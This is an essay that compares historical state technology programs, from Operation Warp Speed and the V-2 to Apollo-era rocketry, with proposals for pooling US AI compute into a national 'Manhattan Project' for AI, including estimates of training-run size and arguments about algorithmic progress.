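In May 2020 the US health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed, aiming to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the program supported six candidates based on three technologies. All six train the immune system to recognise the virus's "spike" protein. Two used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make the protein, two delivered the instructions inside a harmless virus, and two contained the protein itself. The program's leaders wanted this variety in case one technology proved unsafe, ineffective or hard to manufacture.

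Regulators authorised both RNA vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the coronavirus. No licensed vaccine had used the technology before. A third Warp Speed vaccine, which used a harmless virus, followed in 2021. Production was slower than planned, and companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021.

In the draft paper *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, D'Souza and Snyder use this program to show how shared weaknesses affect a set of parallel projects. They use estimates for 20 vaccine candidates to find which four give the best chance of at least one success. The four strongest had a 29% chance each. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.71⁴, or 75%. But three of the four used the same technology, an inactivated virus, which cuts the figure to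 63%. Replacing one of those three with an RNA vaccine raises it to 66%, even though the RNA vaccine alone had only a 22% chance.

D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that Warp Speed's vaccines brought nearly $2 trillion in economic benefits within six months. If success is worth that much, a three-percentage-point difference in the chance of success is worth about $60 billion, more than three times the program's budget of roughly $18 billion. These probabilities come from a model, so they illustrate the reasoning for a mixed portfolio but are not evidence that Warp Speed's organisation worked.

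The program was also less concentrated than its reputation suggests. The companies owned their designs, and no official could order one company to help build another's vaccine. The program's leaders did control the money, and they used emergency powers to get scarce supplies for manufacturers. General Perna, who ran the program's operations, testified that the companies also agreed to measure their main trial results in the same way so that officials could compare the vaccines (Perna, 2021, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*).

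Pfizer, whose vaccine was one of the first two, kept the most distance from the program. Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief adviser, told the trade publication BioCentury that Pfizer had borne all the financial risk and made all the technical decisions with its partner BioNTech. The government's main contribution was a financial incentive to take that risk. Slaoui's team worked day to day with the other five companies. Close management may therefore have mattered for Moderna, but Pfizer's success suggests that a guaranteed customer can sometimes be enough.

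### The V-2: a unified program for a poor weapon

The German Army ran its rocket program much more tightly than its uranium work. In 1936 it settled on a missile with a one-ton warhead and a range of 270 kilometres, and the next year it opened a secret research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Walter Dornberger, an artillery officer, was in charge, and von Braun led the engineering. Popp and colleagues date the program's formal start to mid-1942, but that can only refer to an expansion of the work. The V-2 made its first successful flight in October 1942, four months after Speer's meeting with Heisenberg.

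The German state was divided around the V-2 program. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, describes ministries and armed services fighting over labour and steel with no working system of priorities. In September 1939 the head of the Army declared the project urgent without consulting Hitler, and in November Hitler cut Peenemünde's monthly steel quota from 6,000 tons to 2,000. Neufeld concludes that the disorder helped the program survive as much as it hindered it, and that technical problems caused most of the delays. A unified state under a sceptical Hitler might have cancelled the V-2.

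Canceling the V-2 might have helped Germany. The Army began firing V-2s in September 1944, and Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”*, puts the number launched at about 3,000. They could not reliably hit anything smaller than a large city, and they had no strategic effect. Each cost at least ten times as much as a V-1, the air force's pilotless flying bomb, so the money for 3,000 V-2s could have bought at least 30,000 V-1s, more than the 22,000 Germany launched. Nobody could shoot down a V-2, which was an advantage, but it also meant that the Allies diverted fewer resources to stopping it.

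Popp and colleagues report that the program used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, about a third of whom died. The Allied prisoners who died equipping the factory and building the rocket outnumbered the Allied soldiers and civilians killed in its attacks by more than two to one, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020).

The V-2 program succeeded in producing a working missile, but it was an expensive mistake given how little the missile did for Germany. Dornberger's authority helped him build the rocket but gave him no reason to ask whether it was worth building. The air force's rival project offered a cheaper alternative, but nobody with power over both services used the comparison to stop the V-2.

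### When a second team helped

In 1955 the United States decided to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program planned for 1957 and 1958. A Defense Department committee chose Vanguard, a proposal from the Naval Research Laboratory, over one from von Braun, who worked for the US Army. Vanguard offered better instruments and would not divert rockets from the missile programs. Von Braun's team went on building the Jupiter-C, a rocket for testing missile nose cones. One flew about 5,300 kilometres in September 1956, with ballast in place of a final stage that might have reached orbit.

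The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. In November the Defense Department allowed the Army to prepare a satellite as well. On 6 December the first Vanguard rocket meant to reach orbit rose about a metre, fell back and exploded. The Army launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 84 days after getting permission, and Vanguard put its own satellite into orbit on 17 March.

The second team, the Army's, saved about six weeks, which mattered mainly for American prestige. The greater loss came earlier, because the Army might have beaten Sputnik if the Defense Department had let it try in 1956. As with Abelson's thermal diffusion work for the Navy, another military purpose kept the rejected team going until it was needed. The central authority could correct its poor choice within months because it had not closed the losing team.

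The Air Force created its second team deliberately. In the mid-1950s General Bernard Schriever's office managed the development of Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile. Atlas had steel tanks so thin that they kept their shape only under pressure, and it lit all its engines on the ground because engineers were unsure that one would start at high altitude. In 1955 the Air Force hired another company to build Titan, which had rigid tanks and a second stage that ignited in flight. If either unusual feature of Atlas had failed, Titan would not have shared the problem.

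Atlas worked and entered service in 1959, so Titan, the backup that followed in 1962, was unnecessary for its original purpose. Titan's successor, Titan II, used storable propellants, stayed in service until 1987 and also carried NASA's two-man Gemini spacecraft. Because Schriever's office oversaw both Atlas and Titan, they are an example of parallel approaches inside a concentrated program. They provide little evidence about independent rivals, for which Explorer 1 is better evidence.

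### Japan's two nuclear projects

Japan's wartime nuclear research was about as divided as an effort of its size could be. The Army supported Yoshio Nishina at Riken, a research institute in Tokyo, where his team tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion. The Navy supported Bunsaku Arakatsu at Kyoto Imperial University, whose group was designing a centrifuge. Nishina's apparatus produced no measurable enrichment before fire from an air raid destroyed its building in April 1945. The Kyoto group had not completed a working centrifuge when the war ended.

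Japan's program would probably have failed even if it had not been divided. Nishina's team had one separation column in Tokyo, while the Americans built 2,142 at S-50 and still needed two much larger plants to finish enriching the uranium. Japan also had very little uranium. The two groups at least tried different methods, and merging them would still have left Japan far short of what a bomb required. Japan's program was fragmented and it failed, but it provides almost no evidence that fragmentation causes failure.

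### Two races and many differences

The Manhattan Project, the Uranverein, Apollo and the Soviet Moon program provide only two comparisons. If each race were a coin toss, the more concentrated side would win both a quarter of the time. The winners also differed from the losers in ways other than organisation.

| Difference | Atomic bomb | Moon landing |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Groves had authority over the American routes. German groups kept separate materials | NASA ran Apollo. Soviet design bureaus promoted rival rockets |
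| Money | The American project was 200 to 500 times larger | Apollo cost about five times as much, at the official exchange rate |
| Political commitment | Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in 1942. German leaders never approved a bomb | Kennedy set a deadline in 1961. Soviet leaders approved a landing in 1964 |
| Industry | Bombers could not reach the American plants. Air raids disrupted German work | NASA could test whole rocket stages on the ground. The N1's designers could not |

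The winner had the advantage in every row, so we cannot tell from the results which advantage mattered most. Suppose one theory is that organisation decides such races and another is that money does. Both predict two American victories. If each victory had a 95% chance under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second, seeing both victories multiplies the odds in favour of the first by (0.95/0.90)², or about 1.11. Someone who began 50% confident in the first theory would become about 53% confident.

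Statisticians call this problem confounding, which means that one possible cause varies together with others. Comparing programs within one country removes some of it. The V-2 and the German uranium project had the same army, dictator and war, and the Soviet bomb and the N1 had the same economy. In both pairs, the more concentrated program achieved its technical goal and the more fragmented one did not. But the successful program also had far more money or a much higher priority, so these comparisons rule out some explanations without showing that concentration made the difference.

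The choice of cases may also exaggerate the difference. People remember programs that succeeded or famously lost, and forget most of the rest. For example, the United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew. Secrecy also hides failures. *Fighting Each Other* reports that in 1974 the American newscaster Walter Cronkite told viewers the Russians had never been in the Moon race.

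Forgetting failures makes big programs look more successful than they are. It makes concentration look better than fragmentation only if people forget concentrated failures more readily than fragmented ones. That seems plausible, because a feud between two designers makes a better story than a tidy program that ran into a technical obstacle. Suppose there were 100 programs of each kind, and 30 of each succeeded. Historians write about 15 of the successes of each kind and 35 of the 70 fragmented failures, but only 7 of the 70 concentrated failures. In their books, concentrated programs succeed 15 times out of 22, or 68%, and fragmented programs 15 times out of 50, or 30%, even though the real rate is 30% for both.

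### Poor prospects can cause division

Causation may also run the other way, with a program's prospects determining its organisation. A government has little reason to override powerful institutions for a project it expects to fail. The German Army handed over its uranium project after a 1942 review found no quick military use for it. By early 1943, a committee of physicists had advised the Japanese Navy that a bomb was possible in principle, but that even the United States would probably not build one during the war. Leaving the work to small separate groups was a reasonable response to that advice.

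Good prospects have the opposite effect. Roosevelt gave the bomb serious support after the MAUD report concluded that a weapon was feasible. Stalin started his crash program after Hiroshima proved that one worked. Soviet agents had sent the MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941, but Holloway notes that nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and Beria suspected a trick. Operation Warp Speed started two months after the first human trials of COVID-19 vaccines began.

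If leaders mostly concentrate programs that already look promising, those programs will succeed more often even if concentration does nothing. Organisation would still matter, because a promising project can fail through mismanagement. But a government could not expect to match the Manhattan Project's success by putting a single authority over a technology that nobody yet knows how to build.

### What a close look inside one case can show

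Researchers can avoid some of these problems through process tracing, which means following the steps between a cause and its supposed effect. For division to have stopped a project, one team's work must have been held back by the lack of something that another team in the same country had, and someone must have been able to move it in time. Each of these conditions leaves evidence in letters, budgets and test records, and the claim fails if any of these conditions was not met.

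A program's records can count for much more than its final result. Suppose the records have a 60% chance of showing a team stuck for lack of something a rival held if division seriously harmed the program, and a 15% chance if it did not. Finding such records would multiply the odds of serious harm by four, moving a reader from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one well-documented dispute can be more informative than several more victories by rich, concentrated programs.

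The N1 is the strongest example. Kuznetsov needed engine test stands, but Glushko's missile work occupied most of them, and nobody made Glushko share. Records from the time show each of these steps, so the evidence doesn't depend on a comparison with Apollo. They also show that this shortage was separate from the lack of a stand for testing the whole first stage, which had more to do with money and time.

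In the German case, the same method gives different answers for a reactor and for a bomb. Separate groups held uranium and heavy water that together might have produced a chain reaction by 1945, so division may have kept Germany from a working reactor. But Germany had no bomb program for a shortage of materials to interrupt. It would therefore be a mistake to count its failure to build a bomb as evidence against division, as a simple table of winners and losers would.

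Changes within one program are useful for the same reason. The American bomb project had much the same scientists just before and after Groves took command, yet he obtained a better priority rating in two days. That quick change points to his authority, because the factories and most of the money came later. The Soviet bomb project is less helpful here because Stalin reorganised it and vastly increased its resources at the same time.

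Process tracing still cannot show how often division does harm, or how large the effect usually is. It also depends on which documents survive. Neufeld could use Army Ordnance memos to trace how the V-2 program competed for steel, but Popp and de Klerk had no such internal papers for the uranium project and had to infer its leaders' motives.

### What larger samples measure

Some studies use larger samples, but they address narrower questions. Klein's study of 24 weapon projects supports keeping technical options open, whoever controls the budget, but it doesn't compare one authority with several. The 20 vaccine candidates that D'Souza and Snyder discuss help explain which projects a single funder should combine. But the calculation for these candidates assumes a single funder, so it can't show whether one does better than competing funders.

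A fairer test would include every program above a certain cost, even cancelled and secret ones. Before looking at the results, researchers would record who controlled each program's money and materials. They would then compare programs with similar budgets and technical prospects. It would be hard to find enough of these, because governments that care enough about a technology to put one person in charge usually give that person a lot of money too.

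## What would pooling a country's AI resources buy?

In the historical programs, large budgets mostly came with central authority. American AI development has large budgets but no central authority. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train competing models on separate stocks of chips, and nobody can order them to share. A government that pooled their work would combine their researchers, unpublished methods and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models).

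### Who has proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI?

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission's top recommendation, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That wording doesn't specify whose chips and researchers the program would use.

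In 2025 the Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, repeatedly compared AI to the bomb project and indicated that it would use its powers to help. Berg and Ho thought it unclear what anyone meant by a Manhattan Project for AI, so they defined it as a project that the government starts, that combines private AI resources, and whose spending on compute reaches about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak.

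President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and officials have compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But it uses AI to speed up science instead of trying to build more powerful AI. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the program, counts 342 participating institutions, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies only 19. The subjects range from neutrinos to recovering minerals from old batteries.

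Genesis does have some central control. The department awards the grants, gives the winners access to shared AI models and supercomputers, and plans to drop most projects after a nine-month first phase. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects about one in ten to continue, and some scientists worry that nine months is too short for basic research. The plan resembles Nelson's fighter competition, but his prototypes were all attempts at the same aircraft, while a Genesis project on batteries can't replace a failed one on neutrinos.

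On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Five days later he announced the most recent initiative, a "Super Intelligence Force". Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a four-member team under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the United States in the lead, according to the statement quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

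Coordinating federal agencies is a much smaller job than the one Groves had. None of these announcements put an official in control of the companies' chips or staff, and in December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still training separate models. The country has a large AI-for-science program and a small coordinating team, but no pooled project of the kind Berg and Ho defined.

### How large a model could a pooled project train?

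Writing for the research group Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated the largest training run that a national project could finish by the end of 2027. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest known run as of mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 3, took about 4 × 10²⁶.

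One of their two methods starts from a budget. The Manhattan Project's peak share of national output, 0.4%, would be $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA's peak share in the 1960s, 0.8%, would be $244 billion. (That is the whole agency, not just Apollo.) They suppose that the government spends the larger sum for three years and that 80% of it buys hardware. In 2025 a dollar bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and they expect this to improve by 30% a year. The project would then own

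0.8 × 244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.

Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assume they reach 40% of this speed. They then double the result, because the chips work twice as fast with a less precise number format. Over 100 days, this comes to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A budget at the Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much.

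In their other method, Berg and Ho start from the number of chips the country will have anyway. They extrapolate the sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and multiply by the American share of the world's AI compute. This gives about $230 billion of hardware a year, adding up to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. They estimate that a 100-day run on all of them would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the assumptions of the budget method would give about 1.9 × 10²⁹. That is close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. A run of that size would be 500 times as large as Grok 3's, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

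Electricity looks like a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho suggest. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7, and note that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first. But Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 in data centres with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 30 gigawatts, or about 15 after two more years of the efficiency gains that Berg and Ho expect. Spreading the training run over many existing data centres would avoid the need to supply all that power in one place.

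Much of the 2 × 10²⁹ comes from the growth of the chip industry, which would happen without a national project. Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that putting the country's compute under one organisation would, by itself, give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. Since the largest training runs had been growing by about that factor every year, pooling would put the project about a year ahead. The gain would come only once, because afterwards the project could grow no faster than the supply of chips.

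These estimates assume plenty of money and political support, a steady American share of the world's chips, and no rise in prices when the government starts buying. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan might persuade a government to pool its resources, but would also interrupt Nvidia's supply. They also admit that very large runs need trial runs first, which take time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. Berg and Ho neither recommend nor predict a national project.

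### What private companies have spent since

Companies have already passed both historical spending levels without a national project. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. The table compares this with the other sums, assuming a US economy of about $30.5 trillion, as implied by Berg and Ho's figures.

| Spending | Amount | Share of US output |
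|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, total federal commitment | Over $5 billion | 0.02% |
| OpenAI's planned spending on compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion, scaled to today's economy | 0.4% |
| NASA, peak year of the 1960s | $244 billion, scaled to today's economy | 0.8% |
| AI chips and data centres worldwide, 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion a year | About 3% |

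The last row is not quite comparable with the others because it includes spending outside the United States and spending on chips used to choose advertisements or recommend videos. But even if only half of the money were spent in the United States, that half would be about four times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

The chips are arriving early too. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, three times as many as a year before. If that total triples again in 2026, which Epoch AI considers likely, it will reach about 60 million. Berg and Ho's 27 million would then be less than half of the world's stock, a year before their deadline. So a government that wanted a pooled project might need to get existing chips from their current users, rather than spend on the scale of Apollo to buy new ones.

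Those users extend beyond a few famous companies. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half of Google's 4 million working chips, and Meta's AI laboratory perhaps half of the company's 2.3 million. Together, the five laboratories had about 6 million, which is less than half of the world's working total and between three and four times as many as the largest laboratory had.

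Pooling those five would therefore achieve most of the four- to fivefold gain that Berg and Ho calculated by a different method. But companies use much of this compute to answer customers' questions, so devoting all of it to one 100-day run would mean shutting down ChatGPT and its competitors during that time.

Companies can also rent compute from each other, whereas the Soviet design bureaus had no such market, and Kuznetsov could not have rented Glushko's test stands. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Compute goes to the companies that can pay for it, which in 2026 were mainly the two whose products were selling best. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, their combined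 share will double in about two and a half years. Some concentration is therefore happening without a government project, though in two rival companies.

### Why one leading company's training runs stayed small

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives reason to doubt Berg and Ho's assumption that more chips would mean larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of using the same computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were among the most capable in the world. That is under a quarter of the estimate for Grok 3 and about 1/2,000 of Berg and Ho's pooled run.

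According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. But it covers only most of the released models. Claude Fable 5.0 is one of the exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that it took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that a planned successor will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Other companies may also use more. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks that his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their data, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

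Even so, Nesov's larger guess is more than 100 times smaller than the pooled run, and a shortage of chips doesn't explain the difference. A million H100s running at 40% of full speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, and Anthropic had at least that many at the end of 2025. If the largest runs had grown fourfold every year after Grok 3, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ by now. According to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future ones would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

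Anthropic seems to have found better uses for most of its compute, such as serving customers and testing new methods. This weakens the claim that pooling is worth a year, because Berg and Ho measured the gain against a trend in the size of training runs, and at least one leading company has made rapid progress without following it.

Germany's uranium cubes are a poor comparison for AI chips. Half a reactor's worth of uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 25,000 H100s for four months, and each of the five big laboratories has more than 20 times that many. Dividing the country's chips among several projects therefore doesn't stop any of them. University groups and small companies may well have too few chips for such a run, since they also need compute for experiments. Nobody has shown that any important ability appears only in a run of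 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which none of the big laboratories could manage alone. If such an ability existed, the uranium comparison would apply to them too.

### One larger run or more experiments?

If better methods matter more than larger training runs, a pooled project might do best to use its chips for research. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in Berg and Ho's run would be enough for 2,000 training runs the size of a 2026 Claude model's, or 200,000 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

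AI companies already experiment heavily before they commit to a large training run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it makes such a large investment. The article gives Grok 4 as a cautionary example. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some observers suspect that its algorithms were less advanced. A national project that rushed into one enormous run could repeat that mistake at far greater cost.

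A simple model gives an idea of what more experiments are worth. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows it from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company gets four times as much research compute but no more researchers, its progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. With five times as much, the factor is about 2.1. So the consolidation that Berg and Ho describe would roughly double the pace if the project spent its extra compute on research. The exponents on compute and researchers add up to one, so a project with four times as much of both would advance four times as fast. That is probably too optimistic, because some experiments can't start until others finish, however many chips and people are available.

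It also compares the merged project with a single company that learns nothing from its competitors. If four equal companies instead made different discoveries and immediately heard about each other's, they would together advance as fast as the merged project, and pooling would add nothing. The benefit of a merger therefore depends largely on how much the companies hide from one another and how often they repeat one another's work.

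AI companies do seem to hide things that matter. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". Nesov guesses that the new training methods of 2026 do as much for a model as tripling the compute. If he is right, a company that shared such a method with its competitors would help their next models about as much as tripling their chips would. A government could get some of this benefit by arranging for companies to exchange results without merging, although the companies would have obvious reasons to resist.

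Large runs and experiments are hard to separate because some methods show their value only at a large scale. A laboratory that tests ideas only in small runs may therefore discard its best ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer matched an LSTM that used 6 times the compute. At 10¹⁷ FLOP the advantage was 28-fold, and researchers extrapolate it to 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that some new methods make small models worse.

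Testing many ideas at full size is probably the best use for pooled compute. A company that can afford only a few runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year has to guess which ideas to test at that size, while a project with a hundred times the resources could test many of them. This would be an expensive form of parallel development, like Groves's plants, but it wouldn't require building a separate plant for each option, because the same chips could run another experiment the next day.

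Any merger would also cause delays. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine OpenAI's data on how well its models predict unfamiliar code before the later stages of training. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. It is unclear from the data whether larger training runs or better methods caused the change, but it happened while the companies were competing. If combining their staff, software and data centres delayed this work by six months, that would cancel half of the one-year gain that Berg and Ho expect from pooling.

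## Where does the analogy to AI fail, and where does it hold?

People have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and dozens of other things. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the most popular. She cites Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Martin and Halina warn in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that people who invoke the bomb or Apollo borrow the authority of a famous success, whether or not their own plan deserves it.

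One of the five differences that Martin and Halina described in about 2019 has since disappeared. They doubted that anyone would spend as heavily on AI as the United States had spent on the bomb, but companies have now spent far more. Other differences have held up better.

### A race without a finish line

After the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody at the Manhattan Project doubted that the bomb worked, but AI has no equivalent test. Martin and Halina point out that researchers don't agree on how to recognise artificial general intelligence, and that scientists who study animals have similar trouble deciding which behaviour counts as intelligent.

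The lack of a finish line makes a pooled AI project harder to manage. Groves could judge each plant by how much bomb material it would deliver by a certain date. The head of an AI project would have to compare research directions using test scores. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes such measurements as imprecise and often inaccurate. It would also be unclear when the project should end. Apollo flew its last crew to the Moon in December 1972, but emergency powers over a country's AI companies might last indefinitely.

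A government could still choose a finish line for a national AI project, such as a particular score or scientific result. The Moon landing was also a somewhat arbitrary target, which Kennedy picked partly because the United States had a fair chance of getting there first. But reaching an AI target might do little to end the competition, because rivals would go on improving their own models.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first country to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage only if its AI improved very suddenly and could defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. If AI improves gradually, rivals can build their own and stay roughly level, so no country clearly wins the race. The case for a crash program is therefore much stronger for someone who expects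 a sudden jump than for someone who expects steady progress.

Another difference that Martin and Halina see between the bomb project and AI is less convincing. They write that physicists had done the hard science before 1942, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. But the bomb's designers began with an estimate of the fissile material needed that could be wrong by a factor of ten, and they learned only in 1944 that a gun-type plutonium bomb would fail. And AI companies have improved their models for years without a theory of intelligence.

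### Companies with other customers

The historian Adam Tooze thinks the main difference is economic. In an October 2026 Financial Times column, he describes the Manhattan Project as industrial policy that the state paid for and experts ran. AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) quotes his description of a technology fuelled by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". An opinion article in the South China Morning Post makes a similar point about the Genesis Mission, calling the American government a "tenant" where it was once the owner.

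Private companies did much of the earlier work: DuPont built Hanford, and NASA spent most of its budget on contracts. But only the government wanted to buy a plutonium reactor or a lunar module, so the contractors depended on it. AI companies sell to the public and to other businesses, so their position is more like that of Glushko, who could refuse to build the N1's engines because missile orders kept his bureau in business. An American company with enough paying customers could resist an official who told it to abandon its own approach, unless the law let that official compel it.

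Outside customers can also benefit the country. The Navy's interest in submarines kept work on thermal diffusion going when the bomb program had no use for it. Similarly, a company with its own revenue can keep working on a method that the government's advisers dislike.

Tooze also repeats a colleague's observation that halting the AI boom might cause a stock market crash, whereas winding down the Manhattan Project would not have. That risk makes it harder to slow AI down, but publicly owned programs can be hard to stop too. By 1944, the Manhattan Project's leaders had put so much money and work into it that they would not consider stopping.

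### One weapon or a general input?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would take over the development of the most advanced AI. He expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts that AI will become very powerful and that armies will need it, but rejects the conclusion that the government will take over its development. Armies also need electricity, steel and jet engines, and governments mostly buy these from private industry. Governments keep the last few steps of building a weapon secret. A foreign engineer who understands jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints. Tabarrok expects armed forces to treat AI models similarly, combining them with their own secret data and tools.

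His argument was stronger in 2024, when models needed a lot of help. He cites a test of real programming problems on which GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, a system built to work through such tasks step by step, solved 14 to 23%. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering. As models do more without extra tools, a thief gains more by stealing the model alone, and a government achieves less by guarding only the last steps.

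One reader who replied to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* on the forum LessWrong defends the nuclear comparison. Isotope enrichment was the hard part of making a bomb and the part outsiders could most easily monitor. The reader sees large data centres as the obvious equivalent for AI, even if their output has thousands of peaceful uses.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agree that AI is a general-purpose technology but still want a national program, modeled on Apollo because Apollo was public and civilian. Their program would pay for education, health care, cyber defence, safety research, energy and shared data. They fear that a secret military program would ruin public trust, and cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but is still associated with the bomb.

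Their proposal may have merit, but it has little in common with how NASA ran Apollo, which had one goal, one deadline and one landing plan. A program with half a dozen social aims would look more like the Genesis Mission, so Apollo's success is weak evidence that their proposal would work.

Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better model for AI than either program. The grid began piecemeal in the private sector, amid disputes over its form and who should control it, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

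### How quickly rivals catch up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the American one, even though spies had given it the design. The main obstacles were getting uranium and building the plants to process it. AI spreads much faster, partly because some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download and run the model.

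Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a combined index of tests.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when released |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
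| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

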